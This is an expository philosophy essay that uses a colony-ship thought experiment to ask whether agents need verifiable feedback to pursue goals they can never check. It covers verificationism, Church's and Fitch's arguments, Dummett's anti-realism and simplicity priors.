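# Whether an agent needs verifiable feedback to pursue unverifiable ethical goals

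## What is an unverifiable goal, and what does feedback do for an agent?

A goal is unverifiable when the agent who pursues it cannot check whether it came about. Many ethical goals are of this kind. People leave money to hospitals in their wills, plant slow-growing woods, and campaign for laws that will mainly affect strangers a century later. They also act on moral convictions that no instrument seems able to confirm, such as the belief that a stranger's happiness counts as much as a friend's. In these cases they lack verifiable feedback, which is information that reaches an agent after it acts and lets it reliably check whether a prediction was correct or an aim was achieved. Whether a rational agent can do without such feedback is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In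 both fields, an agent is anything that acts on beliefs in pursuit of goals.

### The colony ship

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship that leaves at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant supercluster, a vast grouping of galaxies. By the time the travellers arrive and found the colony, the universe's expansion has accelerated so much that no message from them can ever reach the people who paid for the ship, or their descendants. Yudkowsky asks whether the launch is worth the effort purely for the sake of the people who will live happily there, or whether the backers should think that the ship stops existing on the way.

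The story illustrates how two people can expect exactly the same experiences and still disagree about whether to pay for a ship. This counters an objection from one reader of the essay, who argued that a person who thinks the universe stops at the edge of what can reach them has nothing to argue about with a person who thinks it goes on, because both expect the same experiences.

The physics is sound on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Suppose a ship travels at close to light speed and stops 10 billion light years out, on a measure that factors out the expansion of space. A signal from there can cover only the remaining 6.5 billion light years, so it never reaches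 Earth. The limit for a reply is therefore half the total, about 8.2 billion light years. Ord estimates that some 20 billion galaxies are within reach but only about 2 billion are within range of a reply, so a ship could never report back from most of the galaxies it could reach.

A nearer colony would only delay the loss of contact. Even an observer who waited forever would see only the early part of a distant galaxy's history. Settlers 5 billion light years away could report their landing and what happened for a very long time afterward, but the lives of their remote descendants would be as unobservable as anything in Yudkowsky's story.

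It is not certain that "never" is right. A horizon of this sort exists only if the expansion of the universe accelerates, as the chapter on the expanding universe in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains, and cosmologists have begun to doubt that it always will. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model to data on galaxies, supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang. In that model, dark energy, the unknown component that drives the acceleration, has recently weakened. Given the model and its starting assumptions, there is a 93.8% probability that dark energy will end up in a state that eventually turns the expansion into a collapse. The overall chance of collapse is far less certain, since the model itself may be wrong. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a "Big Crunch" a remote possibility. Ord notes that the limits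 will need recalculating if the acceleration does not last. The thought experiment still works, since anyone may stipulate that no message returns. But for real backers, "we shall never know" would be a belief about the world, and they could be wrong about it.

### Out of sight, or not open to observation

The backers' goal is unverifiable in two ways. The first is that they cannot check how the settlers fare. The second concerns the value claim behind the goal. They launched because they believed the settlers' happiness would be worth the cost, even though the same money could have relieved people already alive. Observation does not seem able to settle whether they were right, even if a perfect telescope showed them every life in the colony, though some philosophers think that moral claims can be tested against experience.

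An agent may be unable to observe an outcome or unable to verify that it made the right choice, and either problem can occur without the other. A hospital that pays for one heart transplant instead of thirty hip replacements can follow every patient for years, but it still cannot tell from its records whether it made the right trade-off. A dying mother who sets money aside for her small children will not live to see the outcome, though hardly anyone would question her goal.

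Outcomes also differ in how hard they are to observe, and often nobody checks even when somebody could. The economist Paul Niehaus, in *A theory of good intentions*, models a donor who sponsors a child in a developing country and takes pleasure in what he believes about how the child is doing, whether or not it is accurate. If rational, this donor avoids most of the information that could guide his giving and all feedback on its effects. Charities in the model can raise more money by withholding certain kinds of information, and competition between them does not prevent this. The model is theoretical and does not measure how many donors are like this, but it suggests that feedback is sometimes missing because the agent prefers not to have it.

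The colony ship is a more extreme case, in which the agent can never check the outcome but someone else can. The settlers know whether they are happy, but that knowledge cannot reach the agent. The same holds for the dying mother, whose children will find out what became of the money.

At the extreme, no one can ever check the outcome. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed a sealed box in which a machine tortures a person for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. That reader gave the box a strongly negative value, observed or not, as most people would. But the victim knows about the torture while it lasts, so it becomes impossible for anyone to check only after it ends. The colony case contains a stricter example. If the backers want the launch to make the world better than it would have been otherwise, their goal depends on a comparison with a history that did not happen,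 which no one can inspect, including the settlers.

### Beliefs, goals and the backers' sum

A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is true if the world is that way. Yudkowsky's *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012) borrows an example from a psychological test for children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally's belief is a pattern in her brain that doesn't change when the marble moves, so she looks in the basket when she comes back. Beliefs also come in degrees, so an agent may be 98% sure that the sky is blue.

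A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about, as Sally acts to get her marble back. If the world does not match her goal, she tries to change the world, whereas if it does not match one of her beliefs, she ought to change the belief.

Most agents have several goals and have to trade them off, and for this decision theorists use a utility function: a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Say the ship's backers give 100 to a colony that thrives, −20 to a ship that perishes with its crew, and 30 to the good they could surely do by spending the money at home. (The numbers are invented.) They put the chance of a thriving colony at 60%. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so for the launch it is

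0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−20) = 52.

That beats 30, and a backer who goes by expected value launches. The advantage disappears if the chance of success is below about 42%.

This sum includes only what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be. It has no term for whether news of the colony gets home, though the backers could add one if they care about hearing the news.

The usual way to test whether an estimate like 60% is sensible is to check calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the beliefs prove true. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Calibration is measured over many beliefs, so a single case is very little evidence of it. Even if a perfect telescope showed the backers one thriving colony, that would be consistent with both 60% and 90%, and although it would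 fit 90% better, it wouldn't show which estimate was right. The backers need a record of other predictions that they could check, and they have to hope those predictions resemble the one about the colony. Selective feedback, which arrives for some outcomes and not for others, can make that resemblance unlikely.

### What feedback might be for

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an influential early text of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) suggested that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback. By this they meant that the gap between where an agent is and where it is trying to get to controls what it does next. A person lifting a glass of water to the mouth corrects the movement all the way up. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that they believed regulates such corrections, the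 hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

Rather awkwardly, the same paper also lists purposeful acts that run without any correction. A frog strikes at a fly so fast that no nerve signal could get from eye to muscle in time to adjust the strike. This still fits the paper's claim that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", because the frog saw the fly before it struck. Unlike the frog, the ship's backers have had no signal from their goal, the settlers' happiness, because it does not exist yet. They have only seen the supercluster, by light that left it billions of years ago.

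The biologist Ernst Mayr thought the cyberneticians were wrong to treat feedback as essential to goal-directedness. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Mayr held that feedback makes the pursuit of a goal more precise, but that a process is goal-directed because of an inner program, shaped by evolution and sometimes by learning, that starts the process and encodes its end. The philosopher Ernest Nagel sided with the cyberneticians. For him, the marks of a goal-directed system are that it can reach its end by different routes and that it compensates for disturbances on the way. Nagel also objected that nobody can observe Mayr's programs. Okasha replies, convincingly, that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how an observer can tell. In the case of the ship, the two accounts agree while the backers are building, since the backers redesign a faulty engine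 and find new money when the old runs out. The accounts differ after the launch, when the backers can no longer compensate for anything. Only a view like Mayr's then makes it easy to say that what they set going is still aimed at the settlers' happiness.

Signals can also come from something that merely accompanies the goal. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that rise and sink each day, mainly in response to changing light. This movement probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators, but they get no feedback about the predators they avoid.

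Whether the backers need feedback has no single answer, because feedback could serve different purposes in different parts of their calculation. The phrase "a colony that thrives" has to mean something, the 60% has to be a reasonable estimate, and the 100, the −20 and the 30 have to represent goals worth having.

Feedback might be needed, first, to give the words of a goal meaning. Verificationism is the view that a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible experience would count for or against it. If that is right, and only experiences at home count, then "the colony thrives" is meaningless and the backers have no goal at all. This requirement is either met or not, and a possible experience is enough to meet it, so no report has to arrive. Whose experience counts therefore matters a great deal, because the settlers will have plenty. Yudkowsky does not accept the requirement.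 His essay *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012) gives an account in which words refer to distant things through chains of cause and effect. The speaker saw the shipyard that produced the ship, and so can talk about the ship after it has stopped affecting anything at home.

Feedback corrects the beliefs behind the 60% estimate, and the need for it is a matter of degree. *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes a machine that expects a blue sky, not knowing that someone has shipped it to another continent. Its sensor registers the purple-black of night, and it revises its belief about the time of day. An agent whose beliefs had never been corrected in this way would have no basis for estimating the colony's chances. But the correction need not come from the colony. The backers can test the engines near home, run a sealed habitat for decades and study how isolated communities get on. It is hard to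 say how much such tests support a belief about a place nobody can check, and how much support the backers need depends on their margin for error. The launch is still the better act if the true chance is ten points below their estimate, but at twenty points below, keeping the money at home would have been better.

Choosing the numbers for good and bad outcomes is a different problem, because here feedback would have to form or correct the goal itself. Feedback does seem to do this in ordinary life. Someone who has always wanted to farm may try it for a year and stop wanting to, although it is hard to say how much their goal changed and how much they just learned what farming is like. The reader who proposed the sealed box thought that goals don't need feedback. On this view, hunger leads people to feed themselves and compassion leads them to make others happier, and what they value depends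 on how they are made, whether or not they ever see the results. That may explain where the backers' concern for the settlers came from, but they can't use it to decide whether 100 is the right number. With the perfect telescope, they could see how happy the settlers are, but not how much that happiness should count compared with that of the people they might have helped at home. If a goal needs correction by observation, the backers would have the same problem even if the colony were next door.

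## Do claims that no observation could check have any meaning?

If verificationism made "the colony thrives" meaningless, the backers of the colony ship would have no goal. Its best-known advocates were the logical positivists, whose movement grew out of the Vienna Circle, a discussion group that formed around Moritz Schlick in the 1920s. They called their version the verification principle and exempted analytic statements, such as "no bachelor is married", which are true because of logic or the meanings of their words. They hoped to use the principle to dismiss much of traditional metaphysics as nonsense.

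Whether the backers' goal survives depends on what counts as a possible experience.

### How possible a check has to be

In his 1936 essay *Meaning and verification*, Schlick wrote that "the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." He thought that to understand a sentence is to know in which circumstances it would be true, and that anyone who can describe those circumstances has already described a way to verify it. Nobody has to carry out the check for the sentence to have meaning. When someone asked how to verify a claim about the future, Schlick answered that waiting is a perfectly good method.

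Schlick also required only that the check be logically possible, meaning that someone can describe it without breaking the rules of the language. A river that flows uphill passes this test, although the laws of nature rule it out, but a tower that is both 100 and 150 feet high does not. He even allowed checks that would work only if light travelled faster than it does. The backers' case is very similar, since a fast enough signal would bring them news of the colony. He applied the same test to life after death, and held that talk about souls living in a region beyond the sky has meaning if only facts, and not logic, prevent people from perceiving that region.

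Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, gave an example of what the principle was meant to exclude. In an essay that A. J. Ayer reprinted in his anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959), Carnap imagines a man who has invented the word "teavy". The man says that some things are teavy and others are not, but that no signs distinguish them, and which things are teavy will remain an eternal secret. Carnap concludes that sentences containing the word assert nothing, whatever images and feelings the man connects with it. The same conclusion would apply to a backer who insisted that the colony will thrive in a way that no settler could feel and no visitor could detect, but not to one who means by "thrive" that the settlers' children grow up healthy and are glad to be alive.

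Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, reads Schlick as requiring that a check be logically possible, and Carnap as requiring that the laws of nature permit it. Carnap's demand looks more dangerous for the backers, but he accepted indirect evidence. In *Testability and Meaning*, he discusses a prediction about the positions of the planets in a million years. Astronomers cannot go and look, but their observations of the planets today and their many tests of the laws of celestial mechanics together confirm the prediction now. Carnap said the same of claims about past events that nobody saw and about a process going on inside a closed machine. On his account, a sentence about an unobserved event is meaningful if laws that people can confirm connect it closely enough with events they have observed.

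The backers can make such connections using what they know about engines, soils and human beings. Their laws about how people live together for generations are much less reliable than those of celestial mechanics. That is a reason to doubt the 60% probability they give to a thriving colony, but it doesn't make the words "thriving colony" meaningless.

Ayer brought these ideas to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) and added a distinction between verifying a claim in practice and verifying it in principle. His example was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. He could not verify it in practice because no rocket could take him there, but he knew which observations would decide it if he could make them. (A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959.) He contrasted this with the sentence "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution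 and progress". Some philosophers used "the Absolute" as a name for reality as a single whole. Ayer could not conceive of any observation that would settle whether the sentence was true, even in principle.

Ayer was stricter than his Viennese colleagues in one respect. Uebel notes that in 1936 Ayer wanted the speaker, hearer or reader of a sentence to be able to verify it, whereas others accepted verification by anyone. Even so, no law of nature prevented a backer who stayed at home from boarding the ship and checking for herself. "The settlers are happy" becomes meaningless only under a rule that counts only what a person can observe from where she actually is. Neither Schlick nor Carnap nor Ayer proposed such a rule, which would also have made statements about the far side of the moon meaningless.

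### The search for an exact rule

To exclude meaningless claims, the verification principle needed an exact statement, and nobody managed to write one. The University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Verificationism* (2011) go through the attempts. The obvious proposal, which Ayer called strong verification, is that a sentence has meaning only if some finite set of observations would prove it. But then "arsenic is poisonous" has no meaning, because no number of poisonings proves that arsenic is always poisonous. If observations must instead be able to refute the sentence, then "there is at least one red swan" has no meaning, because even a million white swans would not refute it.

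Counting a sentence as meaningful if observations could either prove or refute it doesn't help much. "For every substance there is a solvent" can be neither proved nor refuted. No list of dissolved substances proves it, and a substance that has resisted a thousand liquids may dissolve in the next one. This rule also makes claims about electrons hard to accept, because physicists infer electrons from their observations rather than deducing them.

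The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose essay is also in *Logical Positivism*, raised a more basic objection. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no finite set of observations would prove that they don't. Under strong verification, the claim that unicorns exist therefore has meaning, but its denial has none. That cannot be right, because if a sentence is true or false, so is its denial.

Ayer rejected strong verification and settled for a weaker kind, which requires only that some observation be relevant to whether the sentence is true. In the 1936 edition, a sentence meets this requirement if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation report that those premises do not entail on their own. This definition works well for scientific laws and claims about electrons. A claim about electrons, combined with the rest of physics, predicts what an observer will see in the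 laboratory.

Ayer put no limit on the other premises. Everyone in this debate treats "the Absolute is lazy" as nonsense, but we can add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this apple is red". The two together entail that this apple is red, and the added premise alone does not. So by Ayer's rule, "the Absolute is lazy" has meaning. Anyone can write such an if-sentence for any sentence, so the rule excludes nothing. The Notre Dame notes credit the objection to Isaiah Berlin, and Ayer accepted it.

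In the second edition, of 1946, he tried to repair the definition by controlling which premises are allowed. He now had two grades of verifiability:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation report, or if, together with one or more observation reports, it entails a further observation report that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if, together with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of the premises must be analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

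Hempel pointed out that this is not circular, since it starts with observation reports and builds on them. It also blocks the trick with the apple. The if-sentence is not directly verifiable, because adding observation reports to it does not yield a new one. To derive that the apple is red, one must also assume that the Absolute is lazy.

### Church's proof

Three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that the repair fails, in a review of two pages, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949). A blog post for students, *What Hempel didn't say about Ayer and Church* (2009), gives the argument in letters and logical symbols, but everyday sentences serve just as well. Church needs three observation reports, none of which entails another. Let them be "the lamp is lit", "the bell is ringing" and "the door is open". From these and the nonsense sentence he builds a compound:

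*Either the lamp is not lit and the bell is ringing, or the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy.*

The proof then has three steps.

1. The compound is directly verifiable. Suppose an observer reports that the lamp is lit. That eliminates the alternative with the unlit lamp, so the other alternative must hold, and the door is open. The report about the lamp does not entail an open door by itself, so the compound has yielded a new observation report.
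2. The compound may therefore serve as a premise. Add to it "the Absolute is lazy". That eliminates the alternative with the open door, so the lamp is not lit and the bell is ringing. "The Absolute is lazy" has now helped to produce an observation report, and it counts as indirectly verifiable, unless the compound already entails the ringing bell without any help.
3. Suppose the compound does entail it. An either-or statement entails something only if both of its alternatives do. So "the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy" entails that the bell is ringing. An open door alone does not entail this. "The Absolute is not lazy" therefore yields a new observation report when combined with an old one, and that makes it directly verifiable.

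So for any sentence, either it or its denial passes Ayer's test. With real nonsense the second step is enough, because nobody thinks that "the Absolute is hard-working" implies that bells ring.

Hempel found an even simpler way to get nonsense past the test. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" passes because it entails everything that "this is red" entails. Adding a nonsensical claim to any sentence that passes, using "and", produces another sentence that passes.

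A defender of Ayer might answer Church's sentence with an argument that Hempel accepted in 1959, when he reprinted his essay and withdrew some similar objections he had made to the stricter criteria. Hempel now thought that the rules of logic apply only to statements that are true or false. If "the Absolute is lazy" is neither, then nobody may use it to build a compound and draw conclusions from the result. But Ayer tests a sentence by looking at what it entails. If only meaningful sentences entail anything, one has to know that a sentence is meaningful before one can test it, so the test is useless for finding out which sentences are meaningful.

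Church's proof damages only one kind of verificationism. Uebel distinguishes between a criterion that sorts meaningful sentences from meaningless ones and a theory of what meaning consists in. Ayer's definitions are a criterion, while Schlick's formula is a theory. The proof doesn't apply to Schlick's formula because he never tied it to what a sentence entails when combined with other sentences. But Schlick's view lacks a procedure for deciding hard cases. The person who uses a sentence has to say how it would be verified, and someone else has to judge whether the answer makes sense.

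Hempel concluded that it was "useless to continue the search" for a criterion based on deducing observation reports. He suggested that a sentence has meaning if it can be translated into an artificial language with a vocabulary of observable features. Words for dispositions, which describe how a thing would behave under certain conditions, were hard to translate this way. Suppose that "this stone has a temperature of 20 degrees" means "if a thermometer touches this stone, it reads 20". In the standard logic of the time, an if-sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so a stone that no thermometer touches would have every temperature at once. Carnap proposed fixing the meaning of "temperature" only for things in contact with a thermometer, then gradually extending it as other measuring methods came along. By 1959 Hempel had serious doubts about the whole idea of translation.

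The backers also use words like this. If they hope for a resilient colony, they hope it would survive a drought, though it may never face one.

### Does the principle pass its own test?

Opponents soon asked what observation could verify the verification principle, which doesn't look like a truth of logic. In his introduction to the anthology, Ayer considers treating it as a hypothesis about how people use the word "meaning", but concedes that it would then probably be false, because people do call metaphysical sentences meaningful. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who influenced the Circle deeply, had accepted a similar charge against his own work, calling his propositions senseless and comparing them to a ladder that the reader throws away after climbing it. Ayer thought this a vain attempt to have it both ways, because a principle that states nothing can't be true.

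Carnap preferred to present empiricism as a proposal that scientists should admit a sentence about the world into their language only if it has some suitable connection with possible observations. A proposal is neither true nor false, so the objection that empiricism cannot itself be verified does not apply. He set out four versions, from a strict one that requires complete tests to a liberal one that requires only that some observation could confirm a sentence to some degree. He thought the liberal version was enough to keep out metaphysics and found the stricter ones inconvenient for science, though not mistaken. Hempel agreed that the empiricist criterion is a proposal but denied that this makes it arbitrary. He thought it should fit most of what people already regard as intelligible and help to produce a consistent theory of knowledge.

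This reply meets the objection, but it greatly weakens the positivists' position, because people can decline a proposal. Ayer acknowledged this in 1959, writing that it does not follow that metaphysical statements are neither true nor false "unless one makes it follow". Someone whose goal falls outside Carnap's language has chosen not to speak as he recommends, but he has not shown that she is talking nonsense. He would have to persuade her that his language serves her purposes better. He had a good case for science, but a person deciding what to care about may not have the same purposes as a physicist.

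### Quine and Popper on testing

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that the positivists were wrong to examine statements one at a time, because we can test our beliefs against experience only in groups. In an example from Hempel's essay, the hypothesis that the agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped implies nothing about what a doctor will see in a microscope without a theory of how microscopes work and assumptions about the sample. If the doctor sees no rods, she can reject the hypothesis or conclude that the lens is faulty. Likewise, if the crew of the backers' test habitat quarrel after ten years, the backers may conclude that people cannot live well in sealed settlements, or that they picked the wrong crew.

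If Quine is right, most sentences can't be tested by observation one at a time, so it is a mistake to ask which observations would verify "the settlers are happy" on its own. He also attacked the distinction between analytic statements and all others, which the positivists used to exempt logic and mathematics from verification. In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969) he still tied meaning to evidence, but for larger blocks of theory rather than single sentences. A sentence about the settlers then gets its meaning from its place among the backers' beliefs about space, bodies and minds, many of which they can test at home. The drawback is that a physicist could add a lazy Absolute to a successful theory without changing any prediction. Quine could object that the addition complicates the theory for no gain, but that is a weaker objection than calling it meaningless.

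Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. As Uebel notes, he was marking the boundary of science, and he accepted that sentences outside it could be meaningful. He is often grouped with the verificationists because he emphasized testing, and Ayer, in his introduction, treats Popper's criterion as a rival to strong verification. Ayer objects that it accepts "there are no abominable snowmen", because catching one would refute the claim, but rejects "there are abominable snowmen", because no unsuccessful search would refute it. This objection would be serious if Popper had been defining meaning.

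By Popper's standard, "somewhere in the universe a colony thrives" is not a scientific claim, while "the colony on this planet is thriving 500 years after landing" could be one, since a visitor might find ruins. Both claims have meaning, but the one with a place and a date is preferable because somebody could discover that it is wrong.

### Dummett and the limits of truth

By the 1960s few philosophers still believed in the verification principle, although it has kept some defenders. The British philosopher Michael Dummett revived the connection between meaning and verification in another form, without the Vienna Circle's wish to abolish metaphysics. He questioned whether unverifiable sentences must be either true or false, but he did not call them meaningless.

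Dummett's argument begins with how people learn and use a language. A child learns "it is raining" in situations where both she and her teachers can tell that it is raining, and later shows that she understands the sentence by using it in such situations. When nobody has any way of deciding whether a sentence is true, a speaker can still show that she knows what would count as evidence for it. But Dummett could find nothing she could do to show that she grasps a further condition, one that might hold even though no evidence would ever reveal it. He concluded that to know what a sentence means is to know what would give someone adequate grounds for asserting it. If so, a sentence for which nobody could ever have grounds either way may be neither true nor false. This position is called anti-realism, in contrast to realism, the view that statements about the world are true or false whether or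 not anyone could find out.

In *Truth* (1959), Dummett illustrated the difference with a man named Jones, who died without ever facing danger. A realist may insist that Jones either was or wasn't brave, perhaps because of some hidden fact about his character. Dummett thought the realist had no right to insist on this. If "Jones was brave" means that he would have acted bravely in danger, and nothing that ever happened bears on how he would have acted, there may be no answer to whether he was brave.

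Realists reply that speakers understand new sentences by combining words they already know, rather than learning each sentence separately. Someone who can use "happy", "settler" and "a long way off" correctly in sentences she can check has already shown all she needs to understand "the settlers a long way off are happy". Dummett could answer that this begs the question by assuming that the words contribute the same thing to a sentence nobody can check. The realists' reply seems strong for the colony, since a happy settler is the same kind of thing as a happy neighbour. It is weaker for Jones, because no one has ever observed what a person would have done.

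Dummett later moved closer to the realists on this point. In *Truth and the Past* (2004), he allowed that a statement about another place or time can be true because someone suitably placed there could have established it. On this view, the claim that the settlers are happy can be true, because the settlers themselves are ideally placed to establish it.

### Fitch's paradox

Anti-realists of this kind hold that if something is true, somebody could know it. A short argument appears to reduce this view to absurdity. Frederic Fitch published the argument in *A Logical Analysis of Some Value Concepts* (1963) and credited it to an anonymous referee, whom historians later identified as Alonzo Church.

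Suppose that the first settler to leave the ship has an even number of hairs on her head, and that nobody ever finds this out. Let *p* stand for "she has an even number of hairs on her head", and let K*p* mean that somebody, at some time, knows that *p*. Then "*p* and not K*p*" is true.

1. If every truth is knowable, it must be possible for someone to know this one. So it is possible that K(*p* and not K*p*).
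2. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. This person would know that *p*, and would also know that nobody ever knows that *p*.
3. Nobody can know something false. So it would be true that nobody ever knows that *p*. But this person knows it, which is a contradiction.
4. It is therefore impossible for anyone to know "*p*, and not K*p*". If every truth is knowable, this cannot be a truth. The same goes for every other sentence in place of *p*, so there are no truths that nobody ever knows.

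In symbols, with ◇ for "it is possible that" and K for "somebody knows at some time that", the assumption that *p* → ◇K*p* for every *p* implies that *p* → K*p* for every *p*. So a modest claim about what people could know implies that every truth is known by somebody at some time. Hardly anyone believes that, because nobody ever learns some truths, such as the exact number of hairs on a head when no one counts them.

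Realists take the argument as a refutation and conclude that some truths are unknowable. Anti-realists have tried several ways out. Timothy Williamson, though no anti-realist himself, pointed out in *Intuitionism Disproved?* (1982) that the last step needs classical logic. Dummett preferred intuitionistic logic, in which showing that something is not false doesn't show that it is true. In that logic the argument proves only that no truth remains unknown for ever, and it doesn't follow that every truth is known by somebody. This helps anti-realists less than it seems to, because it still follows that if nobody ever knows that the number is even, it isn't even, and that if nobody ever knows that it isn't even, then it is impossible that it isn't. Anyone who says that the question will stay open for ever therefore contradicts herself. An intuitionist can reply that nobody has adequate grounds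 for saying so, but the backers might think they have excellent grounds.

Dorothy Edgington, in *The Paradox of Knowability* (1985), suggested that someone in a different possible situation could know that, in the actual one, *p* is true and nobody ever knows it. This involves no contradiction, because *p* is known in the other situation and unknown in the actual one. But it is hard to see how someone in a merely possible situation could single out the actual one as the one she knows about.

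In *The Taming of the True* (1997), Neil Tennant proposes restricting the principle to say that every truth is knowable unless the supposition that someone knows it is contradictory. Critics call this ad hoc, since it excludes exactly the sentences that cause the trouble. But the restricted principle is still worth having for anti-realists, because very few of the things people care about have the form "*p*, and nobody ever knows it". The argument against the unrestricted principle also seems to count against Schlick, who believed that no meaningful question is unanswerable in principle. The sentence about the settler's hair breaks no rule of language, and if it is true, logic alone prevents anyone from finding out.

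### What the backers can want

Suppose the backers want the settlers to be happy. Their words have a meaning on every position discussed here. Schlick can describe a way to check whether the settlers are happy, Carnap can point to laws that connect the colony with things people have observed, and Ayer can imagine being there. For Quine, the sentence "The settlers are happy" belongs to a body of theory with many connections to experience. Popper's standard was never about meaning. Dummett, at least in his later work, can let the settlers' own observations make the sentence true, and a realist doesn't need an observer for it to be true.

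The backers may also want the launch to leave more people happy than if the money had been kept at home. The positions differ on this comparison with a history that did not happen. Carnap could say that well-tested laws give some evidence about it, though Hempel complained that there was no satisfactory account of what sentences about "what would have happened" mean. For Dummett, the comparison is like the case of Jones. If nothing in the world bears on how the other history would have gone, there may be no fact about whether the backers achieved their aim. That would also make it harder to assign probabilities to the comparison. The backers' probabilities of 60% for a thriving colony and 40% for a lost ship add up to 100% because one or the other must happen. An anti-realist can't assume that one of the two possible results of the comparison must hold, since the comparison may have no answer.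 Realists can assume this more easily, but some of them also doubt that every question about what would have happened has an answer.

A backer might even hope that a particular settler's remark will be a kindness that nobody, including the settler, ever recognises as one. By Fitch's argument, it is logically impossible for anyone to know that this hope has come true. Yet the hope is easy to understand, and it would be strange to tell her that she wants nothing. The verificationists' objection is strongest against a backer who wants the colony to be "teavy", or to thrive in a sense that she refuses to connect with anything in the settlers' lives.

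None of this applies to the judgement that the settlers' happiness is worth the sacrifices it requires. Ayer took that judgement to express a feeling rather than state a fact.

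## Can there be good reason to believe in things that can never be observed?

A sentence can be meaningful even if nobody has any reason to believe it. Once the colony ship is out of contact, its backers will see the same things whether it flies on or stops existing, so any reason they have to believe it flies on can't come from watching it.

### The photon and the length of a law

Before discussing the colony ship in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky gives a simpler case. Someone sends a photon, a particle of light, into one of the voids between superclusters. Nobody can catch up with it, and eventually the expansion of space puts it permanently out of reach. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to believe that the photon then disappears, because its disappearance would violate the conservation of energy, among other laws.

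One reader replied that physicists inferred the conservation of energy from cases they could examine. If energy can disappear where nobody can look, the law is false there, so it can't be used to rule that possibility out. The objection is fair, and Yudkowsky needs a reason to prefer a law without exceptions to a law with one undetectable exception. The reason he gives is simplicity.

Occam's razor favours simple theories, and Yudkowsky argues that a theory's simplicity depends on how long its description is rather than how many things it describes. A programmer simulating the universe has to write down how matter behaves only once, so a billion extra galaxies take up more memory but need no more code. The razor's traditional wording, that entities should not be multiplied beyond necessity, seems to count against unseen things. Yudkowsky remembers reading, though he couldn't find the source,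 that somebody once used it against the idea that the night sky contains billions of unknown stars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls simplicity of description elegance and distinguishes it from parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of entity a theory contains. More galaxies of a familiar kind make a theory no less simple by either measure.

Yudkowsky takes his measure from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. Programs are strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^n strings of n bits. If they share the probability equally, a theory that takes n bits to write down has a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) of roughly 2^−n.

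Suppose that the known laws of physics take n bits, and that the rule "things vanish at the horizon" takes another k. The prior probabilities are then

laws alone: 2^−n

laws with the vanishing rule: 2^−(n + k)

and the laws alone are 2^k times as probable. If k is 20, that is a factor of 1,048,576. The two theories predict the same observations for anyone at home, so nothing the backers see can change the ratio. If these were the only possibilities, the chance that the ship vanishes would be just under one in a million.

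The backers could manage with much less. They valued the launch at 52 and the alternative use of the money at 30. Suppose that a ship that vanishes counts as −20, like one that perishes with its crew. If the vanishing rule cost only two bits, the ship would have a one in five chance of vanishing, and the launch would be worth

0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × (−20) = 37.6,

which is still more than 30. At one bit the launch would be worth 28, and they should keep the money at home.

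A real vanishing rule would probably need many more than two bits, because it has to define the horizon. Every place has its own horizon, and from the settlers' point of view, Earth passes out of reach. Another of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether someone on board should worry that Earth will stop existing during the journey. A rule that removes the ship but keeps Earth needs extra code to single out one group of observers.

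The exact number of bits depends on the programming language, and anyone could invent a language in which "vanish at the horizon" is a single short command. People's intuitions about length are also unreliable. In *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky observes that explaining Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, to a person takes much longer than explaining Thor, the god of thunder. Thor seems simple only because people already understand anger and don't notice how complicated a mind has to be to produce it.

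### Implied and additional invisibles

Yudkowsky believes that the distant photon goes on existing because the laws of physics imply that it does. He assigns a probability to those laws, which a great many observations support, and the photon's existence is at least as probable as the laws are. He calls this belief in the *implied* invisible. He first thought that he believed in the photon because its survival was the simpler hypothesis, but he decided that this was not quite right.

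Yudkowsky contrasts this with belief in the *additional* invisible, such as believing that a Flying Spaghetti Monster ate the photon or, for no particular reason, that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out. No law implies either event, so each needs its own evidence. If there is none, he recommends leaving the event at its prior probability, which is tiny for any very specific story.

On this account, the backers may believe that the ship continues to exist after they lose contact with it. But they can't simply assume that the crew find a planet with breathable air, because the laws of nature and the state of the ship at departure imply at most a probability of that.

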